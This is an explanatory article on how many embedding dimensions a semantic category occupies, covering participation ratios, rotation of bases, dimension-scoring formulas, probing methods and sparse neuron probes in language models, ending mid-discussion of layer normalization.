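# How many dimensions a semantic category takes in an embedding, and what that means for reading and editing it

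## What it means for a category to sit in few or many dimensions

In machine learning, an embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, a text or another item. Search engines and language models compute with these lists, and items with related meanings tend to have similar ones. A semantic category is a group of items that share some part of their meaning, such as animals or the vocabulary of mathematics. A good set of embeddings holds enough information to tell a category's members from other items, but that information can be concentrated in a few of the numbers or spread over many. In *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017) found that in one set of English word vectors, a few of the 300 numbers dominate for mathematics, while information about animals is spread over many of them. Such a difference may come partly from the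 words themselves and partly from the particular axes used to describe the vectors.

### Where the numbers come from

The first word vectors had named dimensions. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) traces the idea to 1957 work by the psychologist Charles Osgood and colleagues, who placed words on three scales: how pleasant they are, how much emotion they provoke and how much control they suggest. "Heartbreak" becomes (2.5, 5.7, 3.6), and a reader can tell from the low first number that the word is unpleasant.

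Modern vectors rest on another idea from the same decade, the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words with similar meanings tend to occur near the same words. The simplest way to use it is to count those neighbours. In the textbook's counts from Wikipedia, "cherry" occurs near "pie" 442 times, near "data" 8 times and near "computer" twice. The same counts for "digital" are 5, 1,683 and 1,670, and for "information" 5, 3,982 and 3,325. Each word's counts form a vector with three dimensions (also called coordinates), one per neighbour.

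The dot product compares two vectors by multiplying their matching numbers and adding up the results. Dividing it by the product of their lengths gives the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The cosine between "information" and "digital" is 0.996, and between "information" and "cherry" it is 0.018.

A full table of this kind has a dimension for every word in the vocabulary, usually 10,000 to 50,000, and most entries are zero. Learned embeddings are much shorter, with 50 to 1,000 numbers. Word2vec, a widely used method, starts from random vectors and goes through a large body of text. Where "apricot" occurs near "jam", the algorithm shifts their vectors so that their dot product rises. It also draws words at random, such as "Tolstoy", and shifts the vectors so that their dot product with "apricot" falls. After many such steps, words that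 occur near similar words have similar vectors.

Nobody assigns a meaning to any dimension. Jurafsky and Martin note that the dimensions of these short vectors have no clear interpretation, although the vectors work better than long vectors of mostly zeros in every language-processing task. We have to measure whether the animals end up in three of the numbers or three hundred, because the design doesn't determine it.

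### Directions, axes and rotation

A dimension is one slot in the list. A direction is any weighted combination of slots, such as "half of the first number plus half of the third". Taking a vector's dot product with a direction scaled to length 1 measures the vector along that direction, and adding a multiple of the direction moves the vector along it. All the weighted combinations of several directions form a subspace. In four dimensions, for example, the first two axes span the plane of all vectors of the form (a, b, 0, 0).

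The axes are one set of directions for writing vectors down, called a basis, and another basis would work as well for many purposes. If a surveyor lays a new grid over a city at an angle to the old one, every building gets new coordinates but stays where it is. Similarly, rotating the basis of an embedding space changes the coordinates of the vectors but not their lengths or the distances and angles between them.

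Word2vec's training depends on the vectors only through their dot products, so a rotated set of vectors fits the text exactly as well as the original. Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, uses this freedom to look for axes that are easier to interpret, without making the model worse. *Word Embeddings* (2020) states that two spaces that differ only by a rotation are interchangeable in any practical application. This is true of applications that compare whole vectors, but not of interpreting a single coordinate, because a rotation can change what that coordinate represents.

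### The category direction

The simplest measure of how a category lies in the space is the category direction, which is the mean vector of the category's members minus the mean vector of everything else. This vector gives the distance and direction from the centre of everything else to the centre of the category.

The definition leaves open whether "everything else" means the whole vocabulary or some narrower contrast. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, used a narrower contrast for 1,036 concepts in the internal vectors of six language models. For each concept, they had a language model write stories that express it and matched stories that express its opposite, then subtracted the mean vector of one set from that of the other. They treat the concept and its opposite as a single unit because the same concept paired with a different opposite can give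 a different direction.

A mean also needs enough examples. With 8 stories on each side, the direction already separated unseen stories well, but two directions computed from separate samples had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories, the similarity rose to 0.91 to 0.93. Sampling noise affects all coordinates, so a category with few known members can look spread across more coordinates than it is.

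### A worked example in four dimensions

Suppose an embedding has four dimensions, and words in category A average 2 units higher than other words on the first dimension and the same on the rest. The category direction is then (2, 0, 0, 0). Words in category B average 1 unit higher on all four dimensions, so their direction is (1, 1, 1, 1). Both directions have length 2, because √(2²) = √(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2. The average of each category is therefore equally far from the average of other words, but A occupies one dimension and B occupies four.

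Now rotate the space with the matrix whose rows are

½ (1, 1, 1, 1)
½ (1, −1, 1, −1)
½ (1, 1, −1, −1)
½ (1, −1, −1, 1)

Each new coordinate is the dot product of a row with the old vector. For A, every row gives ½ × 2 = 1, so A's direction becomes (1, 1, 1, 1). For B, the first row gives 2 and the others give 0, so B's direction becomes (2, 0, 0, 0). A now takes four dimensions and B takes one, the reverse of before, although the distances between words are the same. The apparent difference between the two kinds of meaning therefore depends on the axes.

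The participation ratio puts a number on the spread. For a direction v with entries v₁, v₂ and so on, it is

PR(v) = (Σ vᵢ²)² / Σ vᵢ⁴

For (2, 0, 0, 0), the sum of squares is 4 and the sum of fourth powers is 16, so the participation ratio is 4²/16 = 1. For (1, 1, 1, 1), both sums are 4, so the ratio is 4²/4 = 4. The ratio ranges from 1, when only one coordinate is nonzero, to the full number of dimensions, when all coordinates have equal magnitude. Small coordinates add little to it, so (3, 1, 1, 1) has four nonzero coordinates but a ratio of 12²/84, or about 1.7. Multiplying the vector by a constant does not change the ratio.

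The formula comes from physics, where it gives the number of sites a wave extends over. In *Localization in tight-binding models with power-law distributed couplings* (2026), it equals 1 for a state confined to one site and N for a state with equal amplitude at all N sites.

A category is concentrated if its information lies mostly in a few dimensions of the given basis, and diffuse if it spreads over many. There is no agreed cutoff, but we can compare a category with a random direction. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, note that the coordinates of a random direction behave like independent draws from a normal distribution. For such draws, the average fourth power is three times the square of the average square, so the participation ratio is about a third of the number of dimensions. In 300 dimensions, a random direction scores about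 100, so a category that scores 90 is about as diffuse as a random direction.

Scherbakov and colleagues report that, in the middle layers of each model family, the median participation ratio across their 1,036 concepts is in the hundreds. The vectors in those models have roughly 3,600 to 4,100 coordinates, so random directions would have participation ratios of around 1,200 to 1,400. The concepts are therefore spread over many coordinates, though somewhat fewer than random directions would be.

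The number of dimensions a category takes depends as much on the basis as on the category. *Using Sparse Semantic Embeddings Learned from Multimodal Text and Image Data* (2018) decoded semantic properties from a dense embedding and from a sparse one, in which most entries are zero, and ranked the decoders' parameters by size. The parameters were fairly even in the dense space, but the top few were very large in the sparse space, so a small number of its dimensions carried most of the information about a property.

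### Dimensions touched and directions needed

Category B involves four dimensions but only one direction. Measuring a word along that direction gives a single number for how B-like the word is. A category can therefore be spread over many dimensions without being complicated or taking up a large part of the space.

Some categories do need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) describes cases in which related concepts lie on a circle, as the days of the week do in some language models. A circle needs a plane, so no single direction can place all seven days. The number of directions and the number of dimensions vary independently, as four cases in the four-dimensional space show:

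| Category | Directions needed | Dimensions touched |
|---|---|---|
| Shift along the first axis | 1 | 1 |
| Shift along (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 4 |
| Circle in the plane of the first two axes | 2 | 2 |
| The same circle after the rotation above | 2 | 4 |

Rotation changes the right-hand column and never the middle one.

The two counts are easy to confuse because researchers call both the "participation ratio". To count directions, they find the perpendicular directions along which a cloud of vectors varies, write λᵢ for the variance along each, and compute (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ². *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes this as a softer way of counting the directions that have any variance. The softer count is useful when a few directions carry most of the variance. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial for neuroscientists,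 gives the example of a signal that formally has ten dimensions but carries 95% of its variance in two. If those two share it evenly, and the other eight share the rest, the participation ratio is about 2.2.

Scherbakov and colleagues measured both coordinates and directions. One concept vector typically draws on hundreds of coordinates, while the whole set of 1,036 vectors in Qwen3-8B has only 10.3 effective directions. That figure is not a sharp limit, since four directions carry half of the set's total variation and it takes 46 to reach 90%. The two results are compatible because the first is about coordinates and the second about directions, but a reader who met them in separate papers could easily think they contradicted each other.

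### The vectors in which people look for categories

Static word vectors, such as those from word2vec or GloVe, give each word one fixed vector, so "mouse" has the same numbers in a text about rodents as in one about computers. Much of the early work on categories and dimensions used these vectors because a list of category words could be converted directly into a list of vectors.

Text embeddings represent longer passages. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026), for example, turned each person's written definition of something such as a plant or a jacket into a vector of 768 numbers. A category is then a set of texts, which can differ in topic, length and style at once.

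Inside a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, each piece of text has a vector that changes from layer to layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream. Every layer reads from it through one matrix and adds its result back through another. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. In principle, rotating the stream and all the matrices that read from it or write to it would not change the model's behaviour.

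Units after a nonlinearity have what researchers call a privileged basis, meaning that their axes have a special status. Each layer contains a block of neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron computes a weighted sum and then applies a fixed function to it, such as replacing negative values with zero. Because the function acts on each coordinate separately, rotating the vector beforehand changes the outcome. Saying that neuron 12 responds to animals is therefore a different kind of claim from saying that coordinate 12 of the residual stream does, even where the measured spread is the same.

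### Local and distributed representation

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts two ways for a network to represent things. In a local representation, one unit stands for each entity. In a distributed one, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities. A local scheme is easy to understand, but it treats all entities as unrelated, so if a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, nothing follows about gorillas. In a distributed scheme the two apes have similar patterns, so a change made for one carries over to the other. The chapter's own proposal combines the two schemes. It is "local at a global scale but global at a local scale", with separate modules for very different kinds of content and distributed patterns inside each. Researchers still test the local hypothesis on today's networks, and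 *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) describes the results as mixed, since some neurons do seem to encode specific concepts and many others have no clear match. A later note, also titled *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), adds that a representation can look distributed merely because it is a rotated copy of a local one. Olah sets this case aside as trivial because rotation leaves the geometry unchanged. That seems right for a theory of what networks can represent, but such a rotation often causes trouble for people who have to work with the stored numbers.

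### What someone with a category wants to know

An engineer studying a category in a set of vectors first needs to find out which dimensions or which direction carry it, and then whether a program can read it and from how much of the vector. In the four-dimensional example, measuring along the category direction works equally well for A and B, but keeping only the first number preserves all of A's shift and only half of B's.

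The number of dimensions a category takes also matters for editing. Setting the first number to zero removes category A's shift entirely, but leaves B's as (0, 1, 1, 1), which still has 87% of its original length. Subtracting the vector's component along the category's direction removes the shift in either case, and adding a multiple of that direction strengthens the category. How much these edits disturb the rest of the vector depends on which other categories share the direction.

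A high value for every animal word is not enough to justify labeling a dimension "animals". The same dimension may also have high values for furniture words, and most of the information about animals may lie in other dimensions.

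## How to find the dimensions that carry a category

Finding a category's dimensions means ranking all the dimensions by how much they reveal about membership, then deciding how many to keep. Scoring each dimension separately with a formula takes the least compute. Searching for a set of dimensions that work well together takes more, and training classifiers on the thousands of neurons in a language model takes more still. All of these procedures produce a short list for any category, even one spread across the dimensions as widely as a random direction, so a claim that a category is concentrated needs a baseline.

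### What chance alone produces

In a random direction in 300 dimensions, the largest 10% of the entries account for about 44% of the squared length. Every coordinate is equally likely to have a large entry, but some entries are much larger than others by chance, and squaring widens the gaps.

That figure follows from the normal distribution of the entries. If c is a cut-off in standard deviations, the entries beyond it in either direction hold a share of the squared length equal to

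2cφ(c) + 2(1 − Φ(c))

where φ(c) is the height of the bell curve at c and 1 − Φ(c) is the area to the right of it. The largest 10% of entries lie beyond c = 1.645, which gives 0.34 + 0.10. Other cut-offs give the following shares.

| Largest entries kept | Share of squared length |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 20% | 65% |
| 50% | 93% |

The participation ratio of a random direction averages about 101 and varies by chance between roughly 80 and 120. A category with a ratio of 40 is therefore clearly more concentrated than a random direction, but one with a ratio of 85 may not be.

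The same arithmetic applies to classifiers. Suppose a category's members and an equal number of other words form two round clouds, with centres 4 standard deviations apart along a random direction. A classifier that uses all 300 dimensions is right about 98% of the time. If it uses only the 30 dimensions where that direction has its largest entries, the distance between the centres falls to 4 × √0.44, or about 2.65 standard deviations, and it is still right 91% of the time. With 30 dimensions picked at random, it is right 74% of the time.

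In this example, a tenth of the dimensions gives most of the accuracy and easily beats a random tenth, even though the category is not concentrated at all. Getting good accuracy from a few dimensions, or beating randomly chosen ones, is therefore weak evidence that a category is concentrated. A better control is to rotate the vectors at random and run the same selection on the new coordinates. If the best 30 original coordinates do no better than the best 30 rotated ones, the category has no special relation to the original axes.

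### Scoring each dimension alone

Şenel and colleagues scored each of 300 dimensions against each of 110 categories. The categories contain 6,559 different words, with an average of 91 per category. They trained the word vectors on English Wikipedia with GloVe, a method that learns from counts of how often words occur near each other, and kept the 50,000 most frequent words.

A category's average value on a dimension is a poor score for how well the dimension carries the category, because the whole vocabulary may have a similar average. Words for jobs average 0.38 on dimension 221, but the whole vocabulary averages 0.37. On dimension 57, jobs average 0.44 and the vocabulary averages −0.05, so jobs differ clearly from other words there.

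They therefore used the Bhattacharyya distance, which is 0 for two identical distributions and grows as they overlap less. If the values of the category's words have mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, those of all other words have mean μ₂ and standard deviation σ₂, and both sets are normally distributed, the distance is

W = ¼ ln[¼ (σ₁²/σ₂² + σ₂²/σ₁² + 2)] + ¼ (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

The first term compares the spreads and the second compares the means, so a dimension can score well on either ground.

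On dimension 133, car words and the whole vocabulary have nearly the same average, −0.08 and −0.04, but the car words have a standard deviation of only 0.15, against 0.35 for the vocabulary. The first term of the score, which compares the spreads, is ¼ ln[¼ (0.184 + 5.444 + 2)] = 0.161. The second, which compares the averages, is ¼ × 0.0016/0.145 = 0.003. Almost all of the total score of 0.164 therefore comes from the difference in spread.

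This score is substantial, since the highest in the table is 0.63. A category with the same spread as the vocabulary would need a mean shift of about 0.40 to match it, ten times the car words' shift. But changing a vector's value on dimension 133 would do little to make it more car-like, because car words are already close to the vocabulary's average there. The category direction, which depends only on means, has an entry of −0.04 at this coordinate. It therefore helps to look at the second term separately when planning to edit vectors.

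#### Strength and concentration

The contrast between mathematics and animals comes from these scores, which are spread over many dimensions for tools as well. The evidence is a bar chart for each category, which readers have to judge by eye. The spread would be easy to measure with the participation ratio, using the scores in place of the squared entries, which gives (ΣW)² / ΣW².

A category's total score over all 300 dimensions doesn't show whether the category is concentrated in a few of them. A category that scores 0.1 on every dimension has a total of 30 and is as diffuse as possible, while one that scores 0.6 on five dimensions and 0 elsewhere has a total of only 3 and is highly concentrated. Of the 110 categories, metals have the highest total and pirate words have the lowest. Şenel and colleagues attribute this to how tightly the words cluster, since the metals are few and closely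 related while the pirate vocabulary is a loose collection.

A category's total also depends on how many words it has. Şenel and colleagues compared their categories' totals with the total for 91 random words. A random set scores above zero because its mean and spread never exactly match the vocabulary's. For normally distributed values, the expected score from this noise is about 1/(4n) per dimension for a set of n words. Over 300 dimensions, that adds up to 0.8 for 91 words and 3.8 for 20 words. Some of the lead of a small category such as metals may therefore be noise, and random sets of the same size as each category would be a fairer baseline.

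#### Testing the scores on unseen words

Şenel and colleagues tested whether the scores generalise by computing them from 60% of each category's words and holding back the rest. For each category, they kept the k largest scores, set the others to zero, and made a score negative where the category's mean on that dimension was below that of other words. They ranked the vocabulary by the sum of coordinates weighted by these scores and counted how many held-back words came near the top. Ranking with only the 25 largest weights found more of them than ranking by the category's centre, even when the centre kept all 300 entries.

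The result shows that 25 well-chosen dimensions carry much of what identifies a typical category in these vectors. It is less informative about category centres, because the two methods weren't compared on equal terms. Şenel and colleagues computed the centres as plain averages of each category's words, without subtracting the mean of other words to get the category direction. They also rescaled all dimensions to the same mean and variance for their own weights but not for the centres. A category direction computed with both steps might have done better.

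A weighted sum can't score middling values on a dimension above both high and low ones. Car words are distinctive for their middling values on dimension 133, but that dimension has a sizeable negative weight for cars, so very low values there raise a word's rank.

#### When the values are not normal

The formula assumes normal distributions. Şenel and colleagues tested their vectors and could not reject that assumption for 255 of the 300 dimensions. Ficsor and Berend, in *Interpreting word embeddings using a distribution agnostic approach employing Hellinger distance*, ran the same test on a public set of GloVe vectors, where only 183 of 300 dimensions passed. They proposed a version without the assumption, which places a small bell curve on each observed value, adds the curves into a smooth estimate of each distribution, and measures the overlap of the two estimates. They also tried the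 Hellinger distance, √(1 − overlap), which stays between 0 and 1, whereas the Bhattacharyya distance, −ln(overlap), has no upper limit. The car words' score of 0.164 corresponds to an overlap of 0.85 and a Hellinger distance of 0.39.

The changes made little difference on these vectors. In the strictest retrieval test with all 300 weights, the original formula found 15.6% of the held-back words and the other three versions found 16.1% or 16.2%. The distribution-free version should matter more for sparse vectors, where most values are zero and a normal curve fits badly.

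Ficsor and Berend also varied the number of weights. With the original formula, they found 13.2% of the words using the 15 largest weights and 15.6% using the 62 largest, the same as with all 300. They conclude that a few dimensions encode a word's meaning. That conclusion seems too strong, because 62 weights are about a fifth of the vector, and the largest fifth of the entries in a random direction already account for 65% of its squared length.

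Scoring dimensions one at a time needs only a word list and a table of vectors, and it takes little computation even for hundreds of categories. It is the sensible first step for static word vectors and for categories with too few members to train a classifier. But it ignores relations between dimensions, so two coordinates that rise and fall together will both score highly, although the second adds almost nothing to the first.

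### Searching for a set of dimensions

To account for such overlaps, we have to judge dimensions as a set. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from vectors. We could find the best set of each size by training a probe on every set of dimensions, but 768 dimensions have 2⁷⁶⁸ subsets, too many to try.

Greedy selection makes the search much smaller. It finds the best single dimension, then repeatedly adds the dimension that most improves the set. It leaves out redundant dimensions because they add nothing, but it can miss two dimensions that are informative only together. It is also slow if each candidate set needs its own probe, because choosing 50 dimensions out of 768 would take more than 37,000 training runs for one property.

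Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, avoid the retraining with a probe built from normal (Gaussian) distributions. For a property such as tense, they fit one multivariate Gaussian to the vectors of past-tense verbs and another to those of present-tense verbs. Each Gaussian has a mean for every dimension and a covariance for every pair of dimensions. The distribution over any subset of dimensions is also Gaussian, with the same means and covariances for those dimensions, so they can score a new subset by simply deleting the entries for the other dimensions. The probe then uses Bayes' rule to turn the two densities at a word's coordinates into a probability for each tense.

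Because this probe has separate means and covariances for each value of the property, it can also use a difference in spread. Given the distributions on dimension 133, it would assign words with values near the middle to the car category and words with extreme values to the rest, which Şenel and colleagues' weighted sum cannot do.

They fitted the probe on one part of the data, chose dimensions by how much probability it gave to the correct answers on a second part, and reported results on a third. The properties were grammatical, such as number, case, gender and tense, in 36 languages. They compared fastText, a set of static word vectors, with the last layer of multilingual BERT, an early transformer model whose vectors have 768 dimensions.

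On average, about 10 dimensions were enough to encode a property in fastText, and about 35 in BERT. The best two fastText dimensions removed 31% of the uncertainty about a property, roughly twice as much as BERT's best two. With 50 dimensions, the gap between the models was 5 percentage points, and adding the rest of the vector improved accuracy little or not at all. The pattern held in most languages, but not in the Indic ones.

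Torroba Hennigen and colleagues have a good reason for preferring uncertainty removed to accuracy as a measure. On Latin, their probe was right slightly over 65% of the time, which is no better than always guessing the most common value, and it removed about zero uncertainty.

These results support the claim that fastText concentrates grammatical properties in fewer dimensions than BERT does. They give weaker support to the claim that both models concentrate them. Thirty-five dimensions are about 5% of BERT's vector, and the 35 largest coordinates of a random direction would hold more than a quarter of its squared length. Repeating the analysis on a rotated copy of the vectors would show how much of the result depends on the stored axes. It is also unclear how well the figures carry over to semantic categories such as animals, which have far more varied members than the past tense does.

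#### Where the Gaussian assumption fails

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues show a pair of fastText dimensions that are informative about grammatical number in Portuguese but visibly not Gaussian, and their Gaussian probe did not favour that pair. Their information estimates also fall after a certain number of dimensions, although adding a dimension can never reduce the true information. They therefore report, for each set of dimensions, the highest estimate for any of its subsets.

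Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) measured the severity of this problem on random sets of BERT dimensions in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*. They estimated the share of uncertainty about the category that a probe removed. A score of 1 is perfect, and a negative score means that the probe is worse than ignoring the vector. The Gaussian probe averaged −0.15 with 10 dimensions, −3.97 with 100 and −1,067 with all 768. Its answers were still right fairly often, but it assigned very high confidence to the wrong ones.

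The alternative is to train a single linear classifier on many different sets of dimensions. In each round, the method draws random sets, replaces all other coordinates with zero, and updates the classifier. It also learns how likely each dimension should be to enter a set. The set is the "latent variable" in the paper's title, an unknown quantity that the model averages over. The trained classifier can score any subset without retraining. On random sets, the better of two versions removed 4% of the uncertainty about the category with 10 dimensions, 31% with 100 and 71% with all 768.

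For six properties, Stańczak and colleagues also trained a separate probe for every subset of dimensions instead of sharing one among them all. This took hours per property instead of minutes, but the separate probes removed more of the uncertainty. With 50 random dimensions, they removed 36% of it, compared with 21% for the shared probe.

The Gaussian probe was as good as the new probe, or slightly better, at selecting small sets of dimensions, but much worse at selecting large ones. BERT's figure of 35 dimensions is therefore best read as approximate.

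With the new probe, gender took more dimensions in Russian and Polish, which have three genders, than in Arabic and Portuguese, which have two. The 30 most informative dimensions for number overlapped between Russian, Polish, Portuguese, English and Arabic more than chance would explain, so the same dimensions seem to encode number in several languages.

This kind of search makes sense when the vectors have up to about a thousand dimensions, at least a few hundred labelled examples are available, and the aim is to find a small set of dimensions rather than to rank them all. Few methods do better than the Gaussian probe for sets of about 20 dimensions, but the latent-variable probe is safer for larger sets.

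### Sparse probes on a language model's neurons

Language models have far more neurons to search. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) studied seven models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The smallest has about 12,000 neurons and the largest about 524,000. A neuron here is a unit after the nonlinearity, not a coordinate of the residual stream.

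*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* trained k-sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that use at most k neurons from one layer, to detect more than 100 features of text. These features included the text's language, a word's part of speech, compound words such as "social security", and a named person's occupation. Training probes for many values of k shows how quickly performance rises as neurons are added.

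Choosing the k neurons is most of the work. The simplest method takes the neurons whose mean activation differs most between examples with and without the feature, which are the neurons with the largest entries in the category direction. Another trains a probe on many neurons, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and keeps the neurons with the largest weights. A third, which takes the most computation, searches for the best possible subset and can prove that the subset is optimal if given enough time. Each method then trains a new probe on the chosen neurons alone.

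Gurnee and colleagues scored the probes by F1, which balances the share of detections that are correct against the share of true cases detected. These are averages over all models and features, taking the best layer each time:

| How the neurons were chosen | 1 neuron | 3 neurons | 8 neurons | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Largest mean difference | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
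| Largest probe weights | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal search, one-minute limit | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The simplest method is almost as good as the one that takes the most compute. Eight random neurons reach 0.755, so someone who hasn't checked that baseline might mistake a score of 0.8 from eight neurons for a discovery.

The ranking of methods may not hold for other data. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) repeats the comparison on concepts that are correlated with one another. Probe weights worked better for very small sets of neurons, and the mean difference generally overtook them between 5 and 10 neurons. This is roughly the reverse of the pattern in the table. Both methods take little compute, so it is reasonable to try both.

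#### What the probes found

Gurnee and colleagues ran a version of the rotation control on compound words in the early layers of a 1-billion-parameter model. They multiplied the neuron activations by a random matrix and selected the best of the resulting mixtures in the same way as they had selected the best neurons. The best original neurons were better predictors than the best mixtures. This is the most direct evidence among these studies that some features line up with stored axes, but it covers only one kind of feature in a few layers.

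Even so, no neuron in those layers was dedicated to a single compound. Three neurons that respond to "social security" also respond to many unrelated phrases, some of which activate them more strongly than "social security" does. The unrelated phrases differ from neuron to neuron, so adding the three activations together separates "social security" almost completely from the other word pairs. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as superposition, the storage of more concepts than there are dimensions. They infer from the sizes of the weights that superposition is most common in the first quarter of the layers.

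Some single neurons in the middle layers are active almost only in French text, in code written in Go, or in patent documents. They may also have a very rare second use that any sample of text could miss.

Larger models used fewer neurons per feature on average, but the change varied by feature. Programming languages and facts about people were concentrated in fewer neurons as models grew, while parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. Some features may spread across more neurons, because a larger model can replace one neuron for words in all capitals with separate ones for abbreviations, constants in code and emphasis.

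Some targets could not be detected accurately from a few neurons. For example, a probe for false statements needed about 1,000 neurons to reach 90% accuracy. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that it had picked up a general response to unexpected words rather than truth.

A short list of neurons can also mislead about what they represent. If a probe does badly with one neuron but well with three, the feature may be in superposition, or it may equally be a combination of simpler features. A model could represent living female soccer players with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for soccer. The neurons a probe finds also depend on its negative examples. A probe trained to tell politicians from random words may find neurons for people in general, while one trained to tell politicians from other people may find neurons for anything political.

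Sparse probes are the practical choice when a model has tens of thousands of neurons or more and plenty of labelled text is available. They can show where a feature is readable, but not whether the model uses it. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) applies the method to learned lists of directions instead of neurons, and tests whether the best one or five directions on a list can solve 113 language tasks.

### Several short lists can work equally well

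Finding ten dimensions that are enough for a probe does not show that the category lies mostly in those ten. If a hundred coordinates each carried a full copy of the same information, a probe using one of them would do as well as a probe using all of them, and the search would return a single dimension even though the category is spread over a hundred.

In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) ranked the 9,984 coordinates across all of BERT's layers by their weights in a trained probe. A new probe trained on the top 400 (4%) labelled parts of speech to within half a percentage point of the accuracy reached with all of them. A detailed syntactic labelling task required the top 1,500 (15%).

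They also tested the ranking by setting 80% of the coordinates to zero in the original probe, without retraining it. For parts of speech, accuracy was 90% with the top fifth of the coordinates and 28% with a random fifth, so the ranking mattered. For the syntactic task, accuracy was 75% with the top fifth and 71% with a random fifth. Information about syntax seems to be spread across almost all the coordinates, even though 15% of them were enough to read it.

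*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports the same problem with a small set of neurons that earlier work had found to predict when a language model will make something up. The neurons' predictions held up on other models and datasets, but the choice of these particular neurons did not hold up in three tests on Gemma 3 4B. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 correlated strongly with other units, so those units could have been used instead. Resampling the data changed the selection moderately, and rankings from sparse and full probes had little in common. The paper proposes such checks as a minimum for any claim to have located a behaviour in a few neurons.

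Sparse probes can miss neurons that a different search would find. In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) went back to scoring every unit separately, using a model that makes predictions from tables of data and emergency-department records with diagnoses as the concepts. They measured how strong and how exclusive the association was between each unit and each diagnosis, then shuffled the labels to see what scores chance would produce. Fewer than 1% of the units passed on both measures. Sparse probes missed the most exclusive pairs, probably because a probe selects the units that predict best together, whether or not they are exclusive.

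Deleting the selected dimensions and repeating the search on the rest shows whether a category is concentrated in a few dimensions or has many copies. If accuracy drops sharply, the first set held most of the information. If a second set does nearly as well, the category is spread more widely than either set suggests, and editing only the first would leave much of it in place.

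## Why some vector spaces have meaningful axes and others do not

A list of the best coordinates for a category is useful only if the coordinates are special in some way. In some vector spaces, the stored axes are arbitrary and result from the random numbers that training started from. In others, something in the network or its training distinguishes the axes from all other directions, and categories can line up with them. To tell which case applies, we have to look at the loss, the number that training reduces, and the optimizer, the rule for changing the vectors at each step.

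### A loss built from dot products

Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, introduced the method that produced the word vectors in which mathematics and animals differ. It gives each word i a vector wᵢ, and a second vector cᵢ for its role as a neighbour of other words. If Xᵢⱼ is the number of times word j occurs near word i, the loss is

J = Σ f(Xᵢⱼ) (wᵢ · cⱼ + bᵢ + b′ⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)²

The function f gives rare pairs less weight, and bᵢ and b′ⱼ are single numbers that adjust for how common each word is. The vectors enter the loss only through the dot products wᵢ · cⱼ.

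Now multiply every vector by the same rotation matrix Q. A rotation matrix satisfies QᵀQ = I, where I is the identity matrix, so

(Qw) · (Qc) = wᵀQᵀQc = wᵀc = w · c

Rotating all the vectors together doesn't change any dot product, so the loss stays the same. GloVe vectors, like word2vec vectors, therefore have infinitely many rotated copies that fit the text equally well.

Extremely few of those copies have mathematics on a single axis. The squared entries of a direction of length 1 in d dimensions add up to 1, so if no axis is favoured, each averages 1/d, and a typical entry has a size of about 1/√d. In 300 dimensions that is 0.058. A coordinate that held half of the squared length would have an entry of size 0.71, about 12 standard deviations from zero.

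The loss alone doesn't guarantee this outcome, because training could still steer toward the rare copies. The starting values and the optimizer must be neutral too. Starting values drawn from one normal distribution favour no direction. Gradient descent, the simplest optimizer, subtracts a small multiple η of the gradient g, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If we rotate the vectors, the gradient rotates with them, and the new step is

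Qw − ηQg = Q(w − ηg)

This is the original step, rotated. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024) gives this proof for gradient descent on random batches of data (SGD) and notes that it also holds with momentum, which carries over part of the previous steps. Because every step rotates, so does the whole course of training, and the finished vectors are as likely to have one orientation as any other.

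### Parts of a network that single out axes or directions

A neuron's nonlinearity breaks the rotational symmetry. For example, ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The results differ, so the choice of axes where ReLU is applied affects what the network computes.

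*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) lists the changes that leave a small ReLU transformer's behaviour intact. We can reorder the neurons, or multiply a neuron's input by a positive number and divide its output by the same number, but we can't mix two neurons. We can rotate the residual stream in any way, so it has special axes only if something else creates them.

Layer normalization, which controls the size of the vectors, is one possible reason that some spaces have meaningful axes. In its standard form, it subtracts the average of all the coordinates from each one, then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor. These separate factors single out the axes, while the subtraction singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), which is not an axis.

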